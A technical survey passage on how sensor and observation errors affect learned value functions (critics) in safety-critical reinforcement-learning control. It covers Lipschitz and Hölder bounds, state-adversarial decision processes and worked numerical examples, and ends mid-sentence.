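# Robustness of learned value functions to input noise in safety-critical reinforcement learning for control

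## Critics, noisy sensors and the three uses of a critic

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. The controller acts on a system such as a robot arm, a car or a drone, receives a numerical reward after each action, and adjusts itself to collect more reward. Many methods for continuous control train two neural networks together, an actor that outputs the action and a critic that predicts how much reward will follow. On a physical machine, both networks get their inputs from sensors and estimators, which make errors. Research on the robustness of learned value functions examines how much these errors distort the critic's prediction and what the machine does as a result. This matters most in safety-critical control, where a wrong action can injure someone or wreck equipment.

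### States, returns and value functions

The state s describes the system completely at one moment. For a car, it might include position, heading and speed. The controller usually receives a less exact observation o, and its policy π maps this observation to an action a. The system then moves to a new state s′ and the controller receives a reward r. The return is the sum of the rewards in a run. Most methods discount later rewards by a factor γ just below 1, so the return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on.

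Benchmarks usually report the average return. Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, introduced the widely used TD3 algorithm and scored it on simulated robots by its average reward over 10 episodes, using unmodified standard tasks and no random exploration. The test did not perturb the observations, so a high score does not show how well the controller works with a bad sensor.

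A value function gives the return to expect. V(s) is the expected return from state s under a given policy. Q(s, a) is the expected return if the controller first takes action a and follows the policy afterwards. The Bellman equation ties the value at one moment to the value at the next:

Q(s, a) = E[ r + γ Q(s′, a′) ], where a′ is the policy's action in s′.

The symbol E stands for the average over everything random in the system's response and in the policy.

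The true Q depends on the system and the policy, and it is unknown during learning. A critic, written Q̂ below, is a neural network that estimates it. Fujimoto and colleagues measured the gap between the estimate and the true value for DDPG, the algorithm that TD3 improves on. On two simulated legged robots, they compared the critic's average estimate over 10,000 states with the policy's discounted return over 1,000 episodes, and found that the critic clearly overestimated. Even an accurate critic does not guarantee good control, because the actor may pick a poor action, or a good action for a state the machine is not in.

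### How the critic trains the actor

TD3 trains its critic by regression. The controller stores each step as a record (s, a, r, s′). For every update, the algorithm draws 100 records at random and computes a target for each, y = r + γ Q̂(s′, a′), which is the right-hand side of the Bellman equation with the network's own estimate filled in. It then adjusts the critic's weights to reduce the squared difference between Q̂(s, a) and y. TD3 keeps two critics and uses the lower of their estimates in the target to counter overestimation. These estimates come from slowly updated copies of the networks, which keep the target from changing abruptly with every update.

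On every second update, TD3 also adjusts the actor. It computes the gradient of the critic with respect to the action, which is the direction in which a small change of action would raise the estimate fastest, and shifts the actor's output that way. The actor therefore learns about reward only through the critic. Lee, Kwak and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing the Q-Gradient Field for Policy Smoothness in Actor-Critic Methods*, describe the actor as an approximation of the action that maximises Q̂ in each state. If the critic's estimate peaks at the wrong action, the updates move the actor's output toward that action.

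Soft actor-critic (SAC), described in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018), follows the same scheme, but its actor samples its action from a distribution. SAC adds a bonus for randomness to the reward, so its critic estimates the return plus the expected future bonus. TD3 adds small, clipped noise to the action a′ in the target so that similar actions get similar values. This noise disturbs the action and does not simulate a faulty sensor.

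### Constraints and the cost critic

A controller that maximises reward alone may accept an occasional collision for the sake of speed. The constrained problem keeps the two apart. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, give the example of a car that earns reward for reaching its goal quickly and must not hit obstacles. Each step carries a cost c as well as a reward, and the task is to

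maximise the expected return, subject to: expected discounted sum of costs ≤ κ,

where κ is a threshold that the designer sets. The limit applies to an average, so a policy can satisfy it and still crash in some runs. Liu and colleagues also prove, for a slightly enlarged class of policies, that wherever breaking the constraint would bring more reward, the best permitted policy has an expected cost of exactly κ. Such a policy has no slack left to absorb a sensor error.

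A cost critic estimates the expected sum of future costs, with c in place of r in the Bellman equation. *Recovery RL* (2020) uses a common variant in which c is 1 in a state that violates the constraint and 0 elsewhere, and the episode ends at the first violation:

Q(s, a) = c + (1 − c) γ E[ Q(s′, a′) ].

The result is a discounted probability of future violation, and the discount matters when choosing a threshold. With γ = 0.95, a collision that is certain to happen 20 steps ahead has a value of only 0.36. By contrast, the sign of a safety value function shows whether failure is still avoidable, and its magnitude gives the margin.

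### Three uses of a critic

An engineer can use the critic to train an actor before discarding the critic, to choose actions while the machine runs, or to determine when a backup controller takes over. Sensor noise causes different problems in each case.

TD3 and SAC controllers normally run without their critics. *Memory-State Critic for Asymmetric Actor-Critic with Application to Vision-Based Pursuit-Evasion* (Louette, Sánchez Roncero and colleagues, 2026) describes the critic in such methods as "not needed at execution". A noisy sensor reading at deployment therefore enters only the actor. How sharply the actor reacts to it depends on the shape of the critic's value function during training.

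The critic is used only in the simulator, so designers can give it information that the machine will never have. In this asymmetric training, the critic receives the true state and the actor receives only observations. Lambrechts, Ernst and Mahajan (2025) note in *A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms* that many recent successful applications relied on this method. They prove that, with linear critics, it removes the error terms that arise when different situations produce the same summary of the actor's past readings.

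However, a critic that receives only the state can bias the actor's training. An actor with partial observations usually keeps a memory of past readings, so two runs can reach the same state with different memories and continue differently. The state alone therefore does not determine the value. Louette and colleagues give the critic both the state and the actor's memory, and prove that this is enough to avoid the bias. They simulated one drone chasing another by camera in an arena where a wall could hide the target, and adding the memory brought a marginal gain over the state-only critic.

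A critic that is discarded after training can still strongly affect the policy. *Privileged Critic Training Enables Sensor-Free Thruster Fault Adaptation in End-to-End RL* (2026) reports on controllers for craft with faulty thrusters. In one fault setting, a simple actor without memory scored 4.8%. The same kind of actor scored 66.4% when only the critic received the true fault during training. The thrusters in that experiment had actually failed, so the result shows the critic's influence on the actor but does not measure tolerance of bad sensor readings.

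A deep Q-network (DQN) has no actor. It suits problems with few possible actions, because the network computes Q̂(o, a) for each one and the controller takes the action with the highest estimate. The noisy observation therefore enters the critic at every step, and an input error changes the action only if it changes which estimate is highest. Suppose braking scores 10.0 and coasting 9.8. If an input error raises both scores by 5, the car still brakes, but if it lowers braking by 0.2 and raises coasting by 0.1, the car coasts.

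*Learning to be Safe* (2020) uses a cost critic to filter the actions that the policy samples, ruling out those whose estimated probability of failure exceeds a threshold. The paper's safety analysis assumes that the critic returns the true failure probability for every state and action the controller has experienced. A wrong sensor reading undermines this assumption even if the critic is perfect, because the critic then returns the failure probability for a different state.

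In a safety filter, the critic only tests proposed actions. Recovery RL trains a task policy to earn reward and a recovery policy to reduce risk. Under the switching rule given in *MESA* (2021), which reuses this scheme, the agent executes the task policy's action if that action's estimated risk is at or below a chosen threshold, and the recovery policy's action otherwise. The absolute level of the estimate matters here because a uniform shift that would not change a DQN's choice can stop the filter from acting or trigger it for no reason.

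Shithil and Liu (2026), in *SEVI*, ran a filter of this sort while a real robot arm learned to insert a USB plug. Their critic estimates the risk and how well its training data support that estimate, and the recovery policy takes over if either the risk or the uncertainty is too high. Training runs averaged 15 unsafe events, compared with 35 for an earlier type of critic that outputs only the risk. When the researchers added distracting objects and rearranged the cables, the critic's balanced accuracy (the average of the shares of unsafe and safe runs it classified correctly) dropped from 0.84 to 0.74, and it caught only 57% of the unsafe runs. Moving a cable changes the physical scene, so the test mixes misleading observations with a changed task. Shithil and Liu claim no formal guarantee against violations.

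### Where input error comes from

Haarnoja and colleagues ran into several kinds of input error when they trained SAC directly on a small four-legged robot. Encoders measured the motor angles and an inertial sensor measured the body's orientation. The researchers left out the yaw angle because drift made it unreliable and walking did not require it. Delays were another problem because a late reading describes where the robot was earlier, so the team gave the networks the current and the past five observations and actions. The error from a delay grows with speed. If a car is moving at 10 metres per second and its position reading is a tenth of a second old, the reading is off by a metre.

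A controller with memory can average away some random noise, because the noise differs from one reading to the next, but it cannot average away a constant bias. Cameras add another source of error, because a neural network has to infer the state from pixels and may get it badly wrong in unfamiliar light or clutter. This inference also slows learning. When Haarnoja and colleagues trained a robot hand to turn a valve, training took 20 hours with camera images and 3 hours when the networks received the valve's position directly.

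### A wrong observation of an unchanged state

In all these cases the observation is wrong but the physical state is unchanged. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, give the example of a car that drives into a wall because it plans from a wrong GPS position. If a car is 2 metres from a wall but its sensor reads 3, the actor chooses the action for 3 metres. The car's next state depends on that action and its true position. Its expected return is therefore neither V(3), which assumes the car is 3 metres away, nor V(2), which assumes the policy acts on a correct reading. Zhang and colleagues formalise this setting as a state-adversarial Markov decision process.

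Much of the literature on robust reinforcement learning studies disturbances other than sensor noise. In a robust Markov decision process, the controller reads the true state, but the system may respond differently than it did in training, for instance because its mass has changed. Other work disturbs the action on its way to the motors or corrupts the reward. A heavy car with perfect sensors can fail to stop in time because it needs more road, while a bad sensor can make an ordinary car start braking too late. Training with extra weight teaches a controller nothing specific about false readings, so success in one kind of test is weak evidence of success in the other.

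### Two models of input error

One way to model input error is with a probability distribution, O(o | s), which gives the chance of each observation o in each state s. Gaussian noise around the true state is a common choice. With a distribution, one can ask for the average return or the probability of a crash. Adding the distribution to the system's dynamics gives a partially observable Markov decision process. Lambrechts and colleagues explain that the best action in such a process generally depends on the complete history of observations and actions.

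The alternative is a perturbation set, B(s), which contains every observation allowed in state s without assigning them probabilities. Usually it contains all o with ‖o − s‖ ≤ ε, where ε is the largest permitted error. One then asks how badly the policy can perform under any choice of observations from the set. Zhang and colleagues argue that fixed observation probabilities cannot capture this worst case, because the most harmful observation depends on the policy and the probabilities are set without reference to it.

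The distance measure also matters. If ε = 0.1 limits each coordinate separately, 16 sensors can all be off by 0.1 at once, which gives a combined (Euclidean) error of 0.4. That is four times the error allowed when ε = 0.1 limits the combined error instead.

Results under one model do not carry over directly to the other. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres is unbounded, and about one reading in 370 is off by more than 0.3 metres. At ten independent readings a second, this happens roughly every 37 seconds, and a proof for ε = 0.3 does not cover those readings. The perturbation set is pessimistic because it allows the most damaging reading at every step, which an ordinary sensor is unlikely to produce.

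The Lipschitz constant L of a function f limits how much an error in the input can change the output. It is the largest ratio of change in output to change in input, so ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖ for all x and y. For example, f(x) = 3x has L = 3, so an input error of 0.1 changes the output by 0.3. If a critic has constant L with respect to the state, and every reading is within ε of the true state, its estimate for a fixed action can change by at most Lε. Lee and colleagues apply the same inequality to the policy to limit how much its actions can differ between nearby states. Because L depends on the steepest part of the function, even if the controller never visits that part, the bound can be much looser than the errors that occur in practice.

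## How steeply a correct value function can change with the state

The true value can change sharply between neighbouring states, and an accurate critic must then change just as sharply. A small Lipschitz constant limits the effect of input errors on a critic's estimate, but it also prevents the critic from matching these sharp changes. Judging a network's sensitivity therefore requires knowing how sensitive the true value is. This means comparing two runs that actually start from different states, with perfect sensors.

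### A bound from the reward, the system and the policy

Suppose two runs start a distance d apart. Three Lipschitz constants limit how different they can become. L_r is the constant for the reward and L_P for the next state, both as functions of state and action, and L_π is the constant for the policy's action as a function of the state. If the next state is random, L_P is defined using the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions of the next state, which is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one into the other.

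The two actions differ by at most L_π d, so state and action together differ by at most (1 + L_π)d. One step later the states are at most gd apart, where g = L_P(1 + L_π), and after t steps they are at most gᵗd apart. The rewards at step t therefore differ by at most L_r(1 + L_π)gᵗd, and discounting multiplies this by γᵗ. Adding up all steps gives a geometric series. If γg is below 1, the series has a finite sum, and the Lipschitz constant of V is at most

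L_V = L_r(1 + L_π) / (1 − γL_P(1 + L_π)).

*Tight Performance Guarantees of Imitator Policies with Continuous Actions* (Maran, Metelli and Restelli, 2022) credits the corresponding bound for Q, which lacks the factor 1 + L_π in the numerator, to Rachelson and Lagoudakis (2010).

With γ = 0.99, L_P = 0.9 and a constant policy (L_π = 0), γg is 0.891 and the bound is about 9.2 L_r. Raising L_P to 1.05 makes γg about 1.04, so there is no finite bound. Feedback in the policy can also remove the bound, since at L_P = 0.9 any L_π above about 0.12 pushes γg above 1.

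Maran and colleagues call the condition "very demanding". Designers usually choose a discount factor close to 1. An L_P below 1 would mean that any two states move closer together under the same actions, and few machines behave this way. A policy with L_π near 0 barely reacts to the state, so it can control very little. For the optimal policy, *DeepMDP* (2019) gives the bound L_r/(1 − γL_P), which does not depend on L_π but still requires L_P to be below 1/γ.

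A value function can change slowly with the state even when the bound's condition fails. Take the system x′ = 1.2x + u with the policy u = −0.5x. The feedback turns it into x′ = 0.7x, so neighbouring runs converge. The bound does not reflect this because it adds the size of the policy's reaction to the size of the system's own growth, although here the two have opposite signs. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) uses separate constants for the effects of state and action on the next state, but its condition also adds the two effects and so fails here too (0.99 × 1.7 = 1.68). *On the continuity and smoothness of the value function in reinforcement learning* (Harder and Peitz, 2024) avoids this problem by treating the system and policy as one. With a combined growth factor L = 0.7, the value function has a Lipschitz constant of at most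 C/(1 − γL), or about 3.3C, where C is the Lipschitz constant of the reward under that policy.

In other systems the bound is exact. Maran and colleagues construct one with a single action, in which the state s moves to L_P s, clipped to lie between −1 and 1, and the reward is L_r s. With L_P = 1.15 and γ = 0.75, the slope of the value function at s = 0 is 7.27 L_r, which equals the bound. Raising γ alone to 0.9 makes the slope infinite.

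### A worked example: recoverable and lost states

The same thing happens at the boundary of the states from which a controller can prevent failure. Suppose that in the earlier system, x′ = 1.2x + u, the control u is limited to between −1 and 1, and the machine fails when x reaches 10. Without control, x moves 20% farther from zero at each step, and the controller can reduce that movement by at most 1 per step.

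The boundary between states where the controller can prevent failure and states where it can't is exactly x = 5. From x = 4.9, the controller can choose u = −0.98, which makes the next state 5.88 − 0.98 = 4.9, so it can hold the system there forever. From x = 5.1, even full force gives 6.12 − 1 = 5.12, and the distance above 5 keeps growing by 20% per step until the machine fails.

Let failure cost 1 and everything else cost nothing, with γ = 0.99. At or below 5 the optimal cost is 0. Above 5 the best policy is to apply full force throughout, which postpones the failure as long as possible. The distance x − 5 reaches 5 after t = ln(5/(x − 5)) / ln 1.2 steps, so the discounted cost is

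γᵗ = ((x − 5)/5)^β, with β = ln(1/γ)/ln 1.2 ≈ 0.055.

At 5.1 this gives t = 21.5 and a cost of about 0.81. The system moves in whole time steps, so the failure comes at step 22 and the cost is 0.99²² ≈ 0.80. The exact cost is a step function just below the smooth curve, with jumps of 1%.

| Starting state | Steps until failure | Optimal discounted cost | Average slope between 5 and the start |
|---|---|---|---|
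| 5 or below | never | 0 | – |
| 5.000001 | 85 | 0.43 | 430,000 |
| 5.001 | 47 | 0.62 | 620 |
| 5.01 | 35 | 0.70 | 70 |
| 5.1 | 22 | 0.80 | 8 |

The cost approaches 0 as x approaches 5 from above, so the function is continuous at the boundary. But its slope is unbounded near the boundary, so it has no Lipschitz constant.

A smaller discount factor removes the steepness, but it also makes distant failures count for very little. With γ = 0.8, the exponent β rises above 1 and the cost curve is flat at the boundary. The state x = 5.1, from which failure is certain in 22 steps, then has a discounted cost of only 0.007.

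### Low sensitivity is not accuracy

If an engineer trains a cost critic for this system and keeps its Lipschitz constant at 2, its estimate can change by at most 0.4 between 4.9 and 5.1, while the true cost changes by 0.80. If the critic is right at 4.9, it gives the doomed state 5.1 a cost of at most 0.4. If it is right at 5.1, it gives the recoverable state 4.9 a cost of at least 0.4. A smooth critic can therefore be accurate over almost the whole range but wrong near the boundary between recoverable and doomed states. In the extreme case, a critic that returns 0.5 for every input has a Lipschitz constant of 0, so sensor error never changes its output, but it can't distinguish recoverable states from doomed ones. Engineers who use penalties to flatten a critic during training therefore need to check its accuracy near such boundaries separately.

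An accurate critic does not make up for a poor sensor either. If the sensor can misread x by 0.1, a reading of 5.0 could mean that x is 4.9 or 5.1, and no function of that single reading can determine whether the machine can still be saved. The designer has to improve the measurement or keep the machine well below 5. Some designers of safety filters instead redefine the value function to be Lipschitz, as in certain reach-avoid problems, where the machine must reach a target without failing on the way.

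### The general pattern

The exponent in the example follows from a general result. A function is Hölder continuous with exponent β if |V(x) − V(y)| ≤ A|x − y|^β for some constant A. An exponent of 1 is the Lipschitz case, and smaller exponents allow infinite slopes. For a bounded state space, a Lipschitz reward and a controlled system with growth factor L, Harder and Peitz distinguish three cases:

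- if L < 1/γ, the value is Lipschitz;
- if L = 1/γ, it is Hölder continuous for every exponent below 1;
- if L > 1/γ, it is Hölder continuous with exponent ln(1/γ)/ln L.

Harder and Peitz's proof resembles the calculation above. Two runs drift apart until the gap is as large as the state space. After that their rewards may be unrelated, but discounting has already shrunk the rewards that remain. Harder and Peitz also construct a continuous-time system that reaches their bound exactly, so no better bound can follow from L, γ, the size of the state space and the reward's constant alone. The guarantee is very weak when the exponent β is small. With β = 0.055, halving the bound on the difference in value requires the states to be about 290,000 times closer together.

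A correct value function can be continuous but have no slope at any point. Harder and Peitz cite the example of the map x′ = 4x(1 − x) on the interval from 0 to 1, with reward x and γ of at least 0.5. This matters for actor-critic methods because the actor follows the critic's gradient. The critic is a neural network that is differentiable by design, so it has a gradient even where the true Q has none.

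In continuous time, the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman (HJB) equation replaces the Bellman equation and links the optimal value to its gradient and the system's rate of change. Cho and Kim (2024), in *On the Stability of Lipschitz Continuous Control Problems*, restate the known result that the optimal value, which solves the HJB equation, is Lipschitz if the discount rate exceeds the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics. The worked example does not meet this condition, because gaps grow at a rate of ln 1.2 ≈ 0.18 per step and the discount rate is only 0.01 per step. Running the controller faster with the same planning horizon in seconds would not help, because both per-step rates would shrink by the same factor.

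Cho and Kim's stability results concern a limit M on how fast the control signal may change, not errors in the measured state. Under the same condition on the discount rate, they prove that raising the limit from M to M + m increases the optimal value by at most Cm/(M + m), for some constant C. As M grows, the value approaches that of the unrestricted problem. An engineer can therefore limit how fast the actuators move without an abrupt loss of value.

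### How chaotic trained controllers are

L describes the worst single step, which may rarely occur in a real run. In *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization*, Wang, Herbert and Gao (2023) instead use the maximal Lyapunov exponent λ, the long-run rate at which small gaps between trajectories grow, roughly as e^(λt). They prove that the value function is Lipschitz at a state if λ is below −ln γ, which is about 0.01 for γ = 0.99. Above that threshold, they guarantee only Hölder continuity with exponent −ln γ/λ, and a counterexample shows that their assumptions cannot guarantee a larger exponent. *Improving Value Estimation Critically Enhances Vanilla Policy Gradient* (2025) describes λ as "typically positive in many continuous-control environments".

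Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured λ for trained controllers. They trained SAC, TD3 and Dreamer V3, which learns a model of its environment, on seven simulated tasks with three random seeds each. They followed small perturbations of the state over 1,000 steps from 20 starting states. Without control, λ was 0 in every task. On a point mass and two cart-pole tasks, SAC and TD3 made λ negative, so perturbed runs converged again. On the three walker tasks and the running cheetah, all three algorithms made λ positive.

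In one walking task, Young and Pugeault changed the initial torso angle by up to 0.0005 degrees in either direction. The runs diverged after about 50 steps, and their total rewards varied significantly. Since both the simulator and the SAC policy were deterministic, the trained policy's return depends on differences this small in the starting state.

Chaotic motion does not always make rewards diverge. On the simple tasks, Dreamer V3 also produced chaotic motion, but the motion stayed in a region of high reward and the rewards of neighbouring runs converged. A positive λ removes the discounted value's Lipschitz guarantee only if it exceeds −ln γ. The experiments measured benchmark rewards, so they do not show how steep a cost critic's target would be for the same robots.

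### Random disturbances smooth the value

Harder and Peitz prove that adding a little Gaussian noise to the system at every step makes the value function differentiable, provided the reward is bounded and differentiable. Unlike sensor noise, this noise changes the system's actual state, so it averages the value over neighbouring states and smooths out abrupt changes.

Suppose that in the worked example, random gusts with a standard deviation of 0.1 push x at every step. For two starting points a distance d apart, the total variation distance between the next-state distributions (the largest difference in the probability they give to any event) is then at most about 4.8d. Because the discounted failure cost lies between 0 and 1, its values at the two points differ by at most about 4.7d if neither has already failed. *Anytime Guarantees for Reachability in Uncountable Markov Decision Processes*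 (2020) makes the same argument for the probability of reaching a target. The gusts remove the infinite slope, but they also make x = 4.9 unsafe, because even with full control force, about one gust in nine carries the system past 5 on the next step.

*Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial Regularization* (Bukharin, Li and colleagues, 2023) builds a general theory on this kind of smoothness. It defines an environment as smooth if the reward is Lipschitz in the state, with constant L_r, and the summed difference in next-state probabilities is at most K times the change in state. For rewards between −1 and 1, the Q-function of every policy then has a Lipschitz constant in the state of at most L_r + γK/(1 − γ), without any condition like γg < 1. V is also smooth if the policy is smooth.

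They also prove that a smooth environment with finitely many actions has a smooth policy close to the optimum. This policy gives each action a probability that rises smoothly with its Q-value, instead of always taking the best action. The closer the policy must be to the optimum, the more sharply these probabilities may have to change with the state.

Maran and colleagues point out that total variation assumptions, like the one in this definition, fail for deterministic systems with continuous states. Two distinct next states count as completely different however close they are, so no finite K exists. Bukharin and colleagues nonetheless name simulated robots and a pendulum as natural examples of smooth environments. The one exception they discuss is the lump-sum reward for landing or crashing in a lunar lander simulation. They argue that it affects only a vanishing fraction of the states,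 so a preference for smooth policies should introduce little bias. This is plausible for average reward but less reassuring for safety, because the states where smoothness fails include the crashes.

### Wasserstein robustness

*Lipschitz Regularity in Wasserstein Robust Stochastic Optimal Control* (Wang and Blanchet, 2026) shows that planning for a worst-case disturbance can also restore a finite slope to the value function. It starts with a counterexample in which the state x, between 0 and 1, doubles at every step until it reaches 1. With a suitable Lipschitz reward and discount factor γ = 2^(−α), for any α between 0 and 1, the value is x^α, which is infinitely steep at 0. Lipschitz rewards and dynamics therefore do not always give a Lipschitz value function.

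They then let an adversary replace a distribution with any other within Wasserstein distance δ. In one formulation this is the distribution of the next state, and in the other it is the distribution of the random noise that drives the system. For every positive δ, the optimal worst-case value is locally Lipschitz, with a bound on its constant that grows like 1/δ as δ shrinks. Moving the starting state by d shifts the next-state distribution by at most L_P d. In effect, this enlarges the adversary's allowance from δ to δ + L_P d, and for small d the extra allowance can lower the value by at most an amount proportional to d/δ.

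The theorem allows any finite L_P, so it covers expanding systems. It assumes non-negative, continuous rewards that are Lipschitz in the state, and it limits how fast rewards and states may grow on average. An all-or-nothing crash penalty does not qualify unless it is smoothed. The noise formulation also requires that a small change in the noise can compensate for a small change in the state, as a gust can in the worked example. The result also depends on how the difference between distributions is measured. If the adversary is limited by Kullback-Leibler divergence, another common measure, it cannot alter a deterministic system at all, so the counterexample still holds.

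The upper bound on the slope can still be very large. For rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99, L_P = 1.2 and δ = 0.1, the part of the bound that depends on δ is 2,400. Values lie between 0 and 100, so at that slope they could cross their full range within about 0.04 units of x.

The robust value is also the value of a harder problem than the original. In the worked example, an adversary that can push x up by 0.1 at every step lowers the boundary from 5 to at most 4.5, so the controller can no longer hold the state 4.9, which it could hold forever without the disturbance.

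## What a policy is worth when it sees the wrong state

A small sensor error can make a controller fail even when the true and observed states are both safe. In the earlier system x′ = 1.2x + u, u is limited to between −1 and 1 and failure occurs at x = 10. With correct readings, the policy u = −0.2x holds the system at any state up to 5. If the sensor always reads 0.2 too low, the policy receives 4.7 at x = 4.9 and applies u = −0.94, so the next state is 5.88 − 0.94 = 4.94. Each step adds 0.04 at first, and after three steps x is above 5, where no control can prevent failure. From step 8 the control is at its limit of −1 and the distance above 5 grows by 20% per step, so the system fails at step 26.

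With γ = 0.99, this failure has a discounted cost of 0.77. A perfect cost critic for the policy returns 0 at both the true state, 4.9, and the observed state, 4.7, because the policy never fails from either when its readings are correct. Liu and colleagues point out that the value under a wrong observation is not the value function evaluated at that observation, because the next state still depends on the true state.

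If only the current reading is wrong, the correct value is Q(s, a), where s is the true state and a is the action the policy takes on observing o. Here that is Q(4.9, −0.94), which is still 0, because with correct readings from then on, the policy would hold the system at 4.94. If later readings are wrong too, Q no longer gives the correct value.

### The state-adversarial decision process

The framework of Zhang and colleagues covers errors that continue throughout a run. It extends an ordinary Markov decision process with the perturbation set B(s) and an adversary ν, an imagined opponent who picks the observation ν(s) from B(s). The theory assumes the adversary always picks the same observation in the same state. A constant sensor bias fits this assumption, but a delayed reading does not, because it depends on the machine's earlier state.

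For a fixed policy and a fixed adversary, π(a | ν(s)) is just another policy that depends on s, so the usual Bellman equation holds:

Ṽ(s) = Σₐ π(a | ν(s)) Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γṼ(s′)].

Here p gives the probabilities of the next state and R the reward. The false state ν(s) appears only in the policy, and the true state s appears everywhere else. For the worst adversary, the equation takes the minimum over all permitted observations:

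Ṽ(s) = min over o in B(s) of Σₐ π(a | o) Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γṼ(s′)].

Zhang and colleagues show that finding this adversary is an ordinary decision problem. The adversary's action is the observation it gives the controller, and its reward is the controller's reward with the sign reversed. It follows that a single adversary is worst in every state, and that choosing observations at random cannot do more damage. Liu and colleagues prove the corresponding result for an adversary that maximises cost.

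The equation also has exactly one solution, which repeated substitution finds. Suppose two guesses at Ṽ differ by at most D in any state. For any one observation, the right-hand sides differ by at most γD, because the guesses enter only through γṼ(s′). Taking the minimum over observations cannot widen this gap. Each substitution is therefore a contraction that multiplies the error by at most γ. With γ = 0.99, about 460 substitutions reduce the error to a hundredth of its initial size. The method requires known transition probabilities and few enough states to update each one individually.

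### An example with three states

Zhang and colleagues use a small example to show how far ordinary and worst-case values can diverge. Three states form a cycle, and in each the controller can stay or move to the next. Moving from S1 and staying in S2 or S3 each earn a reward of 1, and the other choices earn nothing. With γ = 0.99, the highest possible value is 100. Any state can look like any other to the controller.

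The ordinary optimal policy moves on in S1 and stays in S2 and S3, which gives a value of 100 in every state. The adversary can defeat it by reporting S2 when the state is S1, and S1 when the state is S2 or S3. The policy then always picks the wrong action and gets no reward. A policy that flips a coin in every state ignores its observations, so the adversary has no influence on it.

| Policy | Worst-case value in S1 | in S2 | in S3 |
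|---|---|---|---|
| Move in S1, stay in S2 and S3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| Flip a coin | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The other five deterministic policies also mix staying and moving, and they earn 0 in every state. So no deterministic policy does at least as well as the coin flip in all three states. This cannot happen in an ordinary Markov decision process, where some deterministic policy is always at least as good as any random one.

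The example also has no optimal policy among those that use only the current observation and do not change over time. An optimal policy would have to earn 100 in S2 and S3, as "always stay" does. Since the adversary can show it any of the three states when it is in S2 or S3, it would have to stay with certainty whatever it observes. It would then earn nothing in S1, where the coin flip earns 50.

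A designer can avoid this conflict by assigning a probability to each starting state and ranking policies by their average value over those states. If all three states are equally likely, always staying averages 66.7 and the coin flip averages 50. With finitely many states and actions, a best policy always exists under this ranking, because the worst-case average changes continuously with the action probabilities. The best policy depends on the probabilities assumed for the starting states, and it may do very badly from an unlikely one.

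### Errors that leave the best action unchanged

The example relies on the sensor confusing states that need opposite actions. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (2025) argues that in practice the true state and the perturbed observation typically have the same optimal action. It therefore defines a smaller perturbation set, the intrinsic neighbourhood. *On the Tension between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (Li, Lv and colleagues, 2025) describes this set as the observations that cannot change the optimal action. With this restriction, an optimal robust policy exists and is the same as the ordinary optimal policy.

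This assumption is plausible for a video game with a few possible moves but much less convincing for continuous control. If the best steering angle changes with every change in position, the intrinsic neighbourhood shrinks to the true state alone.

Training also produces a trade-off between return without attack and robustness that this theory does not predict. Li and colleagues trained simulated robots with and without a worst-case adversary. For a one-legged hopper, adversarial training lowered the return without attack from 3,081 to 2,101 but raised the lowest return under six kinds of attack from 79 to 1,001. For a four-legged robot, the return without attack fell from 5,381 to 1,709, while the lowest return under attack rose from −3,107 to 1,648. They attribute the lost return to the optimisation, arguing that the strongest adversaries create many local optima where gradient methods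 get stuck at robust but low-scoring policies.

### How much value an error can cost

Zhang and colleagues also bound the lost value for a general perturbation set. Let δ be the largest total variation distance between the policy's action distributions for a true state and for any observation permitted there. If no reward exceeds R_max in size, then in every state

V(s) − Ṽ(s) ≤ 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] R_max δ.

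The proof treats the policy with wrong observations as a second ordinary policy and applies a known bound on the difference between two policies. The denominator is squared because an error can change the action at each of roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps, and each changed action can affect the reward of roughly as many later steps.

With γ = 0.99, rewards between 0 and 1 and δ = 0.01, the bound on the loss is 198, which is uninformative because the value is at most 100. The proof also appears to drop a factor of 1/(1 − γ) from one term, and restoring it raises the bound to 200. *Robust Behavior Cloning Via Global Lipschitz Regularization* (Wu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) proves a bound of R_max δ/(1 − γ)² for non-negative rewards. With the same numbers, this bound is 100, which is still uninformative because it only equals the maximum value.

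The exact worst case follows from a short argument. Imagine two runs from the same state, one with correct readings and one with the worst ones, that share their random numbers as far as possible. At each step the two actions agree with probability at least 1 − δ, and the runs stay identical until the first disagreement. A disagreement at step t can cost at most everything still to come, which is γᵗR_max/(1 − γ). Summing over all steps gives, for rewards between 0 and R_max,

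V(s) − Ṽ(s) ≤ R_max δ / [(1 − γ)(1 − γ(1 − δ))].

| Change in action distribution, δ | Zhang and colleagues | Wu and colleagues | Shared-run bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.001 | 19.8 | 10 | 9.1 |
| 0.01 | 198 | 100 | 50.3 |
| 0.1 | 1,980 | 1,000 | 91.7 |

The last column never exceeds 100 because once a run has lost all further reward, later errors cannot add to the loss. These values are also attainable: if a single wrong action ends all further reward, a policy that errs in 1% of its steps loses 50.3 of its 100. The published bounds are therefore too loose to use at δ = 0.01, but large losses are still possible at that error rate. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) finds the same weakness in a related result, which bounds the error in value caused by an inaccurate model of the system. The original bound becomes vacuous at the high discount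 factors common in reinforcement learning, and the paper replaces it with one that is as tight as possible.

### Bounds on the expected cost

For constrained problems, Liu and colleagues bound the added cost. They assume that the action distribution changes by at most L per unit of observation error, so δ is at most Lε. C_m is the largest cost of a single step. The symbol p_s stands for the highest probability, over all actions, of entering an unsafe state directly from s. If only the reading in s is wrong, the expected cost rises by at most

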